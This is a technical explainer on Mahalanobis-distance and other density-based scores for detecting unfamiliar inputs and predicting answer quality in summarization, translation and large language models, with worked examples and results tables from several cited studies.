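If the coordinates vary independently, the MD is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by the variance of its coordinate. Suppose the mean is at the origin and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the origin, but their MDs are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second MD is larger because the training examples vary little along the second coordinate, so (0, 2) is four standard deviations from the mean.

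MD is closely related to the Gaussian's log-likelihood:

−ln p(z) = ½ MD(z) + ½ ln |Σ| + (d/2) ln 2π

Here d is the number of dimensions and |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Only the first term depends on z, so ranking examples by increasing MD is the same as ranking them by decreasing density under the Gaussian. In the example, the density at (2, 0) is about 1,800 times the density at (0, 2).

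Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this distance with image classifiers. They fitted one Gaussian per class, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored an image by its MD from the nearest class mean. They justified this by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of the same form as a standard classifier's. The matching form does not show that the hidden states are Gaussian, because other distributions can produce it too. As a check, they classified images by the nearest mean and matched the original classifier's accuracy.

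Lee and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance (MD) on a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object. They measured how well it separated photographs of those objects from pictures of house numbers. MD had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the highest class probability. Combining MD scores from several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it raised the AUROC to 0.991. Earlier layers often worked better than the last one.

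The method also worked on text classifiers that identify what a user of a dialogue system is asking for, beating the other methods by a wide margin in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). The paper attributes this to further training on the task, which makes the hidden states of familiar requests similar to one another, so that unfamiliar ones stand out. Translation and summarization have no classes, so a detector for those tasks needs another way to describe familiar inputs.

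### Subtracting a background

Hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, and most of them may have nothing to do with whether an input is familiar. If the training examples follow a Gaussian in 512 dimensions, their MDs average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An input five standard deviations from the mean in one direction has an MD only about 25 higher on average, a difference that ordinary variation in the other directions can easily hide.

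*Relative Mahalanobis distance* (RMD) reduces this problem by subtracting the distance from a second Gaussian, which describes text in general:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Ren and colleagues adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance, MD − MD₀, from earlier work on classifiers to text generation. They fit the background Gaussian, which gives MD₀, to a large and varied collection of text. If 500 of the 512 directions have the same mean and variance in both Gaussians and vary independently of the rest, their contributions cancel in the subtraction. The combined contribution of the other 12 directions to MD has a standard deviation of only 4.9, so a difference of 25 is easy to see.

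In the two-dimensional example, let the background Gaussian also have its mean at the origin, with variances of 4 and 16.

| Point | MD | Background MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 0.25 | 15.75 |
| (10, 0) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The log-likelihood formula shows what the subtraction means. Applying it to both Gaussians gives

RMD(z) = 2 ln( p₀(z) / p(z) ) + ln( |Σ₀| / |Σ| )

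The last term is the same for every input, so RMD ranks inputs by the ratio of their probability under the background to their probability under the training data. The term does shift the zero point, however. Ren and colleagues read a negative RMD as a sign that an example is relatively familiar and a positive one as a sign that it is not. In the example, the last term is ln 64, or 4.16, so the point (2, 0) has an RMD of zero although it is eight times as probable under the training data as under the background. A threshold chosen on familiar examples is therefore safer than zero.

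A more serious limitation is that RMD can miss an input that resembles neither the training text nor general text, because it detects inputs that resemble general text more than training text. The point (10, 0) is five standard deviations from the training mean, but it is just as unusual for the background, so its RMD is the same as that of (2, 0).

### Estimating the covariance

Both distances depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate. For hidden states of 768 numbers, the matrix has 295,296 separate entries. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports estimated variances as small as about 10⁻¹² in some directions. Dividing by such a small variance inflates tiny deviations, so a deviation of 0.00001 in that direction adds 100 to the MD.

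A few odd training examples can also distort the estimate. For example, the five values −1, 0, 0, 1 and 20 have a mean of 4 and a variance of 64.4, so a new value of 6 has an MD of only 0.06. Without the 20, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.5, so the same new value has an MD of 72.

*Robust density estimation*, by Yoo and colleagues, handles each problem separately. It first uses *kernel principal component analysis*, which transforms the hidden states non-linearly and keeps only the directions in which the training examples vary most. It then applies the *minimum covariance determinant*, which looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space the examples take up, so this subset is the most compact. In the example with five values, a subset of four would leave out the 20. Checking every subset is infeasible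 with real data, so the algorithm improves an initial subset step by step.

Discarding directions with little variance can also hide a point's distance from the training data. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary principal component analysis with one direction would keep only the direction with variance 4, so the point (0, 2) would have an MD of zero. The method works only if the discarded directions contain mostly noise.

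Yoo and colleagues tested the method on attacks that swap a few words in a text to change a classifier's answer while keeping the meaning. It had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model, compared with alternatives that included a Gaussian fitted in the ordinary way and the perplexity of GPT-2. The models were all classifiers, so the results don't show how much the method would help with translations or summaries.

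Another remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, such as a matrix with the same variance in every direction. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that shrinkage worked especially well with only five or ten training examples. The plain estimate is least reliable then, because so few examples cannot show how hidden states vary in hundreds of directions.

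### Tests on summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues tested MD and RMD on summarization and translation. They further trained PEGASUS, a pretrained summarization model, on the BBC articles in XSum, and trained a Transformer to translate from English into French on data from WMT, an annual translation competition. They built the backgrounds from collections of web text, using C4 for summarization and ParaCrawl for translation.

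Both systems have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Averaging the encoder's last-layer hidden states over the input tokens gives one vector per input, and averaging the decoder's over the output tokens gives one vector per output. Input and output vectors each have their own pair of Gaussians. For outputs, Ren and colleagues fitted the training Gaussian to human-written references and the background Gaussian to outputs that the model generated from web text. This approach needs no references for the web text, and they suggest that the faults in these outputs increase the contrast between the two Gaussians.

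The table gives each score's AUROC for separating BBC articles from other texts. The dropout row is the average perplexity over ten runs with dropout left on. The last two rows use a classifier instead of the Gaussians.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity with dropout | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
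| MD, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| MD, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| RMD, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| RMD, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Most of the scores detect stories and chats easily. News from other publishers is harder to detect, and the choice of score matters most there. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident about those summaries than about summaries of BBC articles. Output RMD reached 0.958. Averaging perplexities over dropout runs helped only a little, although it took ten times the computation. This result is weak evidence about measures of disagreement such as RMI.

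Output scores worked better than input scores for summaries of news from other publishers. Ren and colleagues suggest that a poor summary, such as one that repeats itself, is very different from the human-written summaries used to fit the training Gaussian. In translation, input scores worked slightly better.

| Score | Law | Medicine | Koran | IT | Subtitles | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
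| Perplexity | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.633 |
| MD, input | 0.511 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.668 |
| RMD, input | 0.389 | 0.840 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| RMD, output | 0.355 | 0.845 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.922 |
| Classifier, input | 0.485 | 0.813 | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.963 |

RMD improved on MD everywhere except on legal text, where it fell below 0.5. Ren and colleagues explain this by counting how much of each test set also occurs in the training data. They found 48.8 percent of the distinct words in the legal text there, compared with 45.4 percent of those in held-out sentences from the model's own training domain. When they also counted sequences of up to four words, the legal text overlapped slightly less than the held-out sentences but much more than the other test sets. By this measure, the legal text resembled the training data, and the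 system also translated it well, so a detector that accepts it is arguably right.

This explains why plain MD gave an AUROC near 0.5. With RMD, legal sentences scored as more typical than the held-out ones. The drop in AUROC from 0.511 to 0.389 can only come from the background term, because the rest of the score is the same. When Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with sentences from C4, the AUROC of input RMD on legal text fell further, to 0.269. Legal sentences are probably unusual for web text, so subtracting a large background distance makes them look familiar. On the other test sets, changing the background moved the AUROC of input RMD by at most 0.05, which supports the claim that the method is not very sensitive to this choice.

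An AUROC also doesn't show which features of a text affect the detector's score. Ren and colleagues investigated this by deleting one sentence at a time and recomputing the score. In one news article, tweets with emojis raised the score and the main text lowered it, so the score seemed to depend on text left over from the web page rather than on the article's subject.

### A classifier instead of two Gaussians

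Since RMD needs background text anyway, an engineer can train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. Ren and colleagues used *logistic regression*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden-state vector and converts it into a probability. They used the sum, before it is converted, as their score.

The two methods are mathematically close. If the collections are equally large, the log-odds that a vector z comes from the background are

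ln( p₀(z) / p(z) ) = ½ RMD(z) + constant

When both Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in MD and MD₀ cancel. RMD is then a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, the same form that logistic regression uses. With separate covariance matrices, RMD can also represent curved boundaries. In the two-dimensional example, both Gaussians are centred on the origin, and RMD gives (0, 2) and (0, −2) the same score, which is higher than the origin's. A weighted sum cannot score both points above the origin because they lie on opposite sides of it.

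Despite this limitation, the classifier usually did better on summarization, most clearly on the CNN and Daily Mail inputs (0.997 against 0.828). On translation, each method did better on some test sets. However, the classifier gave largely overlapping scores to news from other publishers and casual chats, while RMD placed the news between the BBC articles and the chats. This difference matters if a system should still summarize a CNN article but refuse a chat log.

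### What averaging over tokens hides

All these scores reduce a text to the average of its token vectors. Very different texts can have the same average, as Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD*. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

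Their method starts by writing MD as a sum of squared differences, each along one direction w:

MD(z) = Σ_j (w_jᵀ z − w_jᵀ μ)²

It then replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted one. Each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of wᵀz, where z is the token's vector, so tokens further along w count more. For w = (1, 1), the familiar tokens have values of 2 and −2 along w, and their weighted average is 1.93 because the first token gets almost all the weight. The unfamiliar tokens both have the value 0, as does their average. The squared difference between the two averages is therefore 3.7. With plain averages, it would be zero. The method learns the directions from familiar texts and leaves the language model unchanged.

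Hofmann and colleagues repeated both tasks from Ren and colleagues with some changes to the data and training. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar datasets for summarization and eight for translation. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to nearby training examples without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

| Score | Summaries, input | Summaries, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
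|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 0.638 | – | 0.723 |
| MD | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.774 |

On summarization, AP-OOD improves on MD by enough to matter in practice. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of BBC articles, MD on the inputs also accepted 92 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD accepted 13 percent. The improvement on translation was much smaller, perhaps because a sentence has fewer tokens, so averaging over them loses less information.

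Not all of the repeated baselines matched the original results. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.417, close to the original 0.424, but output MD had an AUROC of 0.627, far below the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues reported. This might be because the 2026 study fitted its output Gaussian to generated summaries instead of human-written ones. If a model sometimes summarizes BBC articles poorly, the Gaussian is fitted partly to poor summaries, so they count as normal.

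The studies disagree just as much on translation, where perplexity detected IT texts with an AUROC of 0.913 in the 2026 study and 0.343 in the earlier one. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the good performance of perplexity in translation to the source sentence, which constrains a translation more than an article constrains its summary. That cannot explain why perplexity did so badly on the same task in the earlier study. The earlier translation model trained for two million steps and the later one for 100,000, so how well perplexity detects such texts may depend heavily on how long the model has trained. For now, results from one trained model do not reliably predict results from another.

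### More than one cluster

Another objection is that the Gaussian has a single peak. Suppose the training examples form two equal clusters along a line, centred on −5 and 5, each with a variance of 1. The single Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. The MD is 25/26, or 0.96, at the centre of either cluster and 0 halfway between them. The midpoint therefore scores as the most typical point, although the real density there is about 134,000 times lower than at the centre of a cluster.

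A background Gaussian doesn't necessarily help. If it is also centred on 0, with a variance of 100, the RMD is 0 at the midpoint and 0.71 at the centre of a cluster, so the midpoint is still wrongly scored as closer to the training data. Classifiers avoid much of this problem by fitting one Gaussian per class. Darrin and colleagues argue that this solution is not available for text generation, where the only obvious classes are the tokens of the vocabulary.

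Plots of encoder hidden states from translation models, reduced to two dimensions, support the objection. The points form several groups, which the mean used for MD does not represent well. The plots cast doubt on the single-peak assumption, but they don't show how many detection errors it causes. With 512 dimensions, two clusters that differ in only one direction affect only one of the 512 terms in the distance. MD would not detect the gap between them, but an input at the midpoint would look exceptionally typical only if the clusters differed in many directions.

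Comparing MD with nearest neighbours tests the single-peak assumption more directly, because both scores use the same hidden states and nearest neighbours can follow clusters of any shape. In Hofmann and colleagues' table, nearest neighbours did worse than MD on summarization inputs, the same on translation inputs, and slightly better on outputs. Ren and colleagues also got mixed results on inputs, where nearest neighbours did better than MD for CNN and Daily Mail articles (0.887 against 0.651) but worse for the 38 publications (0.743 against 0.799). If the single peak were MD's main weakness, nearest neighbours should do better more consistently. The comparison is imperfect, though, because MD adjusts for how much each direction varies, which Lee and colleagues found helps, and nearest-neighbour scores normally don't.

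Darrin and colleagues use the model's token distributions instead of its hidden states. Their Rényi and Fisher–Rao detectors, whose formulas appear in the section on probability and entropy, compare these distributions with either the uniform distribution or the nearest stored average from familiar inputs. The version with stored averages makes no assumption about the number of clusters. They tested the detectors on small translation models built for one language pair and on a chatbot trained for task-oriented conversations.

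| Detector | Another language | Another subject | Another kind of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Rényi, uniform reference | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fisher–Rao, uniform reference | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Rényi, stored averages | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fisher–Rao, stored averages | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The other languages were mostly close relatives of the expected one, such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish. That model often copied the Catalan sentence or translated only a few words. A Rényi detector was best in every column, though not always the same version. The best version's lead over MD was clearest for changes of subject, such as medical text, and small elsewhere. These results don't isolate the effect of clusters, because the Rényi detectors also use different information than MD does.

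The uniform version needs no training examples and scored each input in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 3 for MD and 90 for the version with stored averages. Darrin and colleagues found that values of α close to zero tended to work better, and that storing more than about 1,200 examples made little difference.

All these tests used models trained for a single task, which clearly defined the familiar inputs. Darrin and colleagues also tried BLOOMZ, a large multilingual model that can translate on request. Its training had not specifically included German, so they used German sentences as the unfamiliar input. The results were weak for a difference as obvious as a change of language, with an AUROC of 0.66 for MD, 0.58 for the Rényi detector with a uniform reference and 0.71 for the one with stored averages.

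Unfamiliar input is also harder to define for large language models. Hofmann and colleagues note that text outside these models' broad training data is hard to find. The models are also trained in several phases on different data, and it is unclear which phase should define what is familiar. A Gaussian fitted to 10,000 legal contracts can show whether a new input resembles those contracts, but not whether the model saw similar text during pretraining.

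## Using density scores to predict whether an answer is good

A high density score shows that an input is unfamiliar, but the model may still handle it well. In Ren and colleagues' summarization tests, output RMD was good at distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail articles from the BBC articles in the training data. But human raters gave summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles an average of 3.1 out of 5, only a little below the 3.5 for BBC articles. Refusing every unfamiliar article would therefore withhold many usable summaries and still let through some poor summaries of familiar ones.

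### Human ratings of summaries

Ren and colleagues collected the ratings in a second experiment, which used the same scores to predict quality. They took 100 summaries from each of four datasets: BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories, and chat dialogues from SAMSum. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the median rating counted as its quality. Summaries of Reddit stories averaged 2.3, and summaries of chats averaged 1.9.

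They compared each score with the ratings using *Kendall's rank correlation*, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that the rankings agree on 63 percent of pairs. In the table, a positive value means that lower uncertainty goes with better summaries. The NLI row uses a separate model that checks whether the article entails the summary, and the last two rows combine several scores.

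| Score | BBC articles | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | SAMSum chats | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| RMD, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| RMD, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| NLI model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and output RMD, summed ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
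| Perplexity and both RMDs, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity predicts quality best on BBC articles and hardly at all on chats, while output RMD shows the opposite pattern. With only 100 summaries per dataset, chance alone can easily produce correlations between about -0.13 and 0.13, and the drop in perplexity's correlation from 0.256 to 0.068 is near the limit of what chance could explain. But Ren and colleagues found a similar decline with an automatic quality metric, which makes the trend more credible.

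In the last column, input RMD has a correlation of 0.336 over all four datasets, but its correlation is close to zero within three of them. When four groups of 100 summaries are pooled, about three quarters of all pairs consist of summaries from different datasets. A score can therefore do well on the pooled data just by ranking chats as less familiar than news, because the summaries of chats are worse on average. This is useful to a service that receives both news and chats, but it would not help a service that receives only BBC articles find the bad summaries.

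Output RMD does better within the unfamiliar datasets, perhaps because it is computed from the summary itself. A repetitive or irrelevant summary can lie far from the human-written references even when the article looks like many others in its dataset.

Perplexity predicted quality better in translation, where Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT, a neural metric. Its correlation with quality was between 0.22 and 0.39 on each of ten test sets, while that of input RMD never exceeded 0.20 and was sometimes negative. Across all the test sets together, the correlation was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for input RMD and 0.361 for the sum of their ranks. The sum slightly outperformed COMET (0.336), a separate network used here to rate translations without a reference.

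### Combining distance with probability

Perplexity and RMD have different scales, so adding the raw values would let one of them dominate. Ren and colleagues instead convert each into a *percentile rank*, which is 100 times the output's position in a sorted list of N outputs, divided by N. They then add the two ranks:

PR_sum = PR(perplexity) + PR(RMD)

If an output ranks 60th of 200 by perplexity and 180th by RMD, its percentile ranks are 30 and 90, which add up to 120. The method doesn't require quality labels, but it ranks each output against a list of outputs, so the same output gets a different score if the list contains more chats.

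Adding the ranks also lets a low rank on one score cancel a high rank on the other. An output with the highest RMD and the lowest perplexity gets a sum of about 100, the same as an output in the middle of both rankings. The translation models in Malinin and Gales's experiment copied French sentences with high confidence, and these copies could have a high RMD and a low perplexity.

The regression in the last row of the table learns how much weight to give each score. Ren and colleagues trained it on a random 10 percent of the data to predict ROUGE-1, which counts words that a summary shares with a reference. It did only slightly better than the sum of ranks. When they withheld the worst-scoring outputs, the two combinations gave similar results, and the remaining outputs had the best average quality at almost every rejection rate. The sum of ranks rejected Reddit stories and chats first,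 and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN articles until it had rejected about 30 percent of the total.

*Hybrid uncertainty quantification* (HUQ) combines two scores in a way that depends on the kind of input. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues designed it for classifiers that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023). They assume that classifiers make mistakes both on unfamiliar texts and on familiar texts close to the border between two classes. One score, U_E, measures unfamiliarity and is usually a density score such as MD. The other, U_A, measures ambiguity and can be one minus the highest class probability. HUQ then works with ranks in a stored set of examples.

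| Kind of input | Condition | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | U_E ≤ δ_min and U_A ≤ δ_max | Rank of U_A among the familiar examples only |
| Familiar but ambiguous | U_E ≤ δ_min and U_A > δ_max | Rank of U_A among all examples |
| Unfamiliar | U_E > δ_min | (1 − α) × rank of U_E + α × rank of U_A, both among all examples |

Suppose the stored set has 1,000 examples, of which 200 count as familiar. A familiar, clear text can score at most about 200, because HUQ ranks it only among the familiar examples. A familiar but ambiguous text with an ambiguity rank of 950 among all examples scores 950. An unfamiliar text with a distance rank of 900 and an ambiguity rank of 600 scores 750 if α is 0.5. An engineer chooses α and the two thresholds using held-out examples with known labels.

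Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ on eight classification datasets with two models. With MD as the density score, HUQ outperformed both of the scores it combines on six of the eight datasets for each model, though sometimes only slightly. It added less than 5 percent to the computing time, while an ensemble added 400 percent.

The gains were smallest on datasets whose test texts differed most from the training texts. The paper's explanation is that most mistakes there come from unfamiliar texts, which a density score already detects. Its results do not fit that explanation well, because on the three datasets with the largest differences, the density score used in this analysis did worse alone than the class probability, though only slightly on one of them.

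### Why whole-text distances fail on general language models

It is hard to define what is familiar to a general language model because its pretraining data are vast and usually secret. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out that closeness to these data might also be a poor predictor of answer quality, because a model can perform badly on some of the tasks the data cover.

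A false answer comes from the same model as a true one, so its hidden states are not necessarily unusual. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this as one reason MD and RMD did poorly in their 2026 test of 46 scores, where each was among the five worst in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differ in one word, and both are typical answers to a geography question.

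Averaging the token vectors hides further differences, but measuring each token's distance first and then averaging the distances preserves some of them. Suppose familiar tokens have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 along some direction. An answer with one token at 3 and one at −3 then has a whole-text distance of 0 but an average token distance of 9. For a fixed Gaussian, the average token distance always equals the distance of the average vector plus a term, missing from whole-text distance, for how widely the tokens spread around that vector.

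### Measuring the distance of each token

The 2025 paper replaces both the reference data and the averaging. Its full method has six steps:

1. Collect prompts, let the model answer them, and grade every answer.
2. Keep the tokens of the good answers. For short answers, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, an answer has to match the reference exactly. For summaries and most long answers, it needs an AlignScore above 0.3. AlignScore is a trained model's estimate of how well one text supports another.
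3. At every layer of the language model, fit a Gaussian to the hidden states of the tokens kept.
4. For a new answer, calculate the MD of each token at each layer and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer. A relative version, like RMD, subtracts the distance from a background Gaussian fitted to answers to more general prompts.
5. Compress these numbers into ten with principal component analysis, because distances at different layers tend to rise and fall together, which can make a regression overfit.
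6. Train a linear regression to predict the negative of the answer's quality from the ten numbers. The sequence probability can serve as an eleventh input.

Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) call the result of step 4 ATMD, or ATRMD in the relative version, and add an S for "supervised" to the name after step 6. They fit the Gaussians and the regression on separate parts of the graded answers. Tokens used to fit a Gaussian tend to lie closer to its centre than new tokens do, so a regression trained on them would learn from distances that are too small. After training the regression, they refit the Gaussians on all the graded answers.

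They tested the method on eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 408 to 5,000 graded training examples per dataset. The table gives the PRR for Llama. Quality means accuracy for the last two datasets and AlignScore for the others. SAR, the relevance-weighted score from the section on meaning, uses five sampled answers. SAPLMA is a small neural network that predicts whether an answer is true from the hidden states of one middle layer. The methods in the last two columns combine the relative token distances with sequence probability, using either the regression from step 6 or HUQ.

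| Dataset | Sequence probability | SAR | SAPLMA | Distances and probability, regression | Distances and probability, HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
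| MedQUAD (medical advice) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
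| Simple average | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

On average, the two combinations clearly beat the other scores. For Gemma, the same average is 0.47 for the regression, 0.44 for HUQ, 0.37 for SAPLMA and 0.29 for sequence probability. The combinations add only 5 to 8 percent to the time needed to generate an answer, while SAR adds 700 percent.

The regression's advantage varies by task and model. On trivia, it hardly improves on sequence probability, which needs no extra computation. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it does little better than random rejection, while perplexity has a PRR of 0.24. The large gain on multiple-choice questions does not appear with Gemma, where sequence probability (0.78) is slightly ahead of the regression (0.77).

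Some of the regression's gain over sequence probability also comes from sequence probability's bias against long answers. For Gemma, sequence probability has a negative PRR on both sets of medical questions, at −0.21 and −0.07. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, reaches 0.20 and 0.32. The regression still does better, at 0.30 and 0.53, but its margin over perplexity is smaller than its margin over sequence probability.

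The paper also reports results for variants of the method. Distances computed from middle layers usually worked better than those from the last layer. Skipping step 2, so that the Gaussians describe all answers instead of only good ones, lowered the PRR of the token distances by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The exact quality threshold had little effect on most datasets, and the number of components had little effect once there were more than five. On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples gave results only slightly worse than thousands did.

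### Checking single claims

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a false claim. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore also scored individual claims written by Mistral 7B and used AUROC to measure how well the scores detected false ones.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claim probability | 0.620 |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | 0.716 |
| SAPLMA | 0.489 |
| Supervised token distances | 0.647 |
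| Supervised token distances and CCP, regression | 0.739 |
| Supervised token distances, HUQ | 0.750 |

CCP, which is based on whether the likely alternatives to each word would change the claim, did considerably better than the distances, and its scores need no training labels. The distances are useful here mostly as an addition to CCP. Adding them raised its AUROC by about 0.02 with the regression and slightly more with HUQ.

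### Moving to a new task

Grading a few hundred answers is feasible for one known task, but a general assistant gets many kinds of requests for which nobody has graded answers. To test the supervised scores under this condition, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained them on 400 examples from each dataset except one, using AlignScore to measure quality, and tested them on the dataset left out. The table shows the PRR for Llama, with quality again measured by accuracy for MMLU and by AlignScore for the other datasets.

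| Left-out dataset | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | Distances and probability, regression | Distances and probability, HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

On MedQUAD, the regression falls from 0.58 to 0.30, below sequence probability, which is one of its inputs. HUQ is safer, but on three of the five datasets it is almost identical to sequence probability, so the distances add almost nothing there. Its clear success is on multiple-choice questions, where it scored higher with training data from other tasks (0.77) than with graded multiple-choice answers (0.61). This is hard to explain, and it suggests that the results depend heavily on where the thresholds happen to be set.

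These results also depend on the quality metric. On SAMSum, the regression trained on AlignScore outperforms sequence probability (0.31 to 0.22) when answers are also graded with AlignScore. It does worse (0.21 to 0.45) when they are graded with ROUGE-L, which counts words that two texts share in the same order. A supervised score may therefore partly learn features specific to the metric used to grade its training answers.

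### Whether a supervised score still measures density

The 2025 method uses labels twice, and each use changes what the score means. Step 2 uses them to collect the model's good answers, then measures distance from those answers instead of from the model's training data. A large distance then means that an answer is unlike the ones that were right. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but it no longer shows whether the model has seen similar data.

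The regression in step 6 can also have negative weights, so a larger distance can lower the uncertainty. Suppose it adds 0.3 times the distance at one layer and subtracts 0.2 times the distance at another. If both distances are 10, the uncertainty is 1. If the second distance rises to 20, the uncertainty falls to −1, even though the answer is further from the reference tokens. The regression's output is better described as a prediction of quality from distances. The experiments test how well it finds bad answers and false claims, so they do not show whether it detects unfamiliar inputs.

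When a density score is used to predict quality, a natural baseline is a classifier trained directly on hidden states, such as SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces SAPLMA to the observation that hidden layers carry signals about whether a model treats a statement as true. The main results table gives the distances an advantage over SAPLMA because it combines them, but not SAPLMA, with sequence probability. Without sequence probability, the supervised relative distances have an average PRR of 0.35 over the eleven datasets for Llama, compared with 0.31 for SAPLMA. For Gemma, the averages are 0.373 and 0.368, and SAPLMA is ahead on six of the eleven.

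By this comparison, most of the lead over SAPLMA comes from adding sequence probability. The distances may still help by summarizing the hidden states more compactly. A regression on ten numbers is less able to memorize its training examples than a neural network with thousands of inputs, which could explain why the distances beat SAPLMA at checking claims (0.647 against 0.489). The tests on new tasks do not show whether the distances alone are better than SAPLMA, because both distance scores there include sequence probability. Testing both methods with and without sequence probability would make that comparison fair.

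Newer methods vary in how much they rely on labels. *Anatomy of a Lie* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, fits a mixture of Gaussians to measurements taken while a model answers. The paper describes this calibration as free of hallucination labels, but it does need the correct final answers, which the paper calls weak supervision. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) trains on pairs of hidden states from true and false answers. The training raises the density of states from true answers and pushes states from false answers into low-density regions, so that low density comes to indicate error.

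At the other extreme, *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) stores hidden states from a model's normal output and measures a new state's average distance to its nearest neighbours among them. It sets a threshold on this distance so that a small, chosen share of the normal states would count as unusual. Such a score can show that a state is abnormal for the model, but it may miss mistakes the model makes regularly, because they are part of its normal output.

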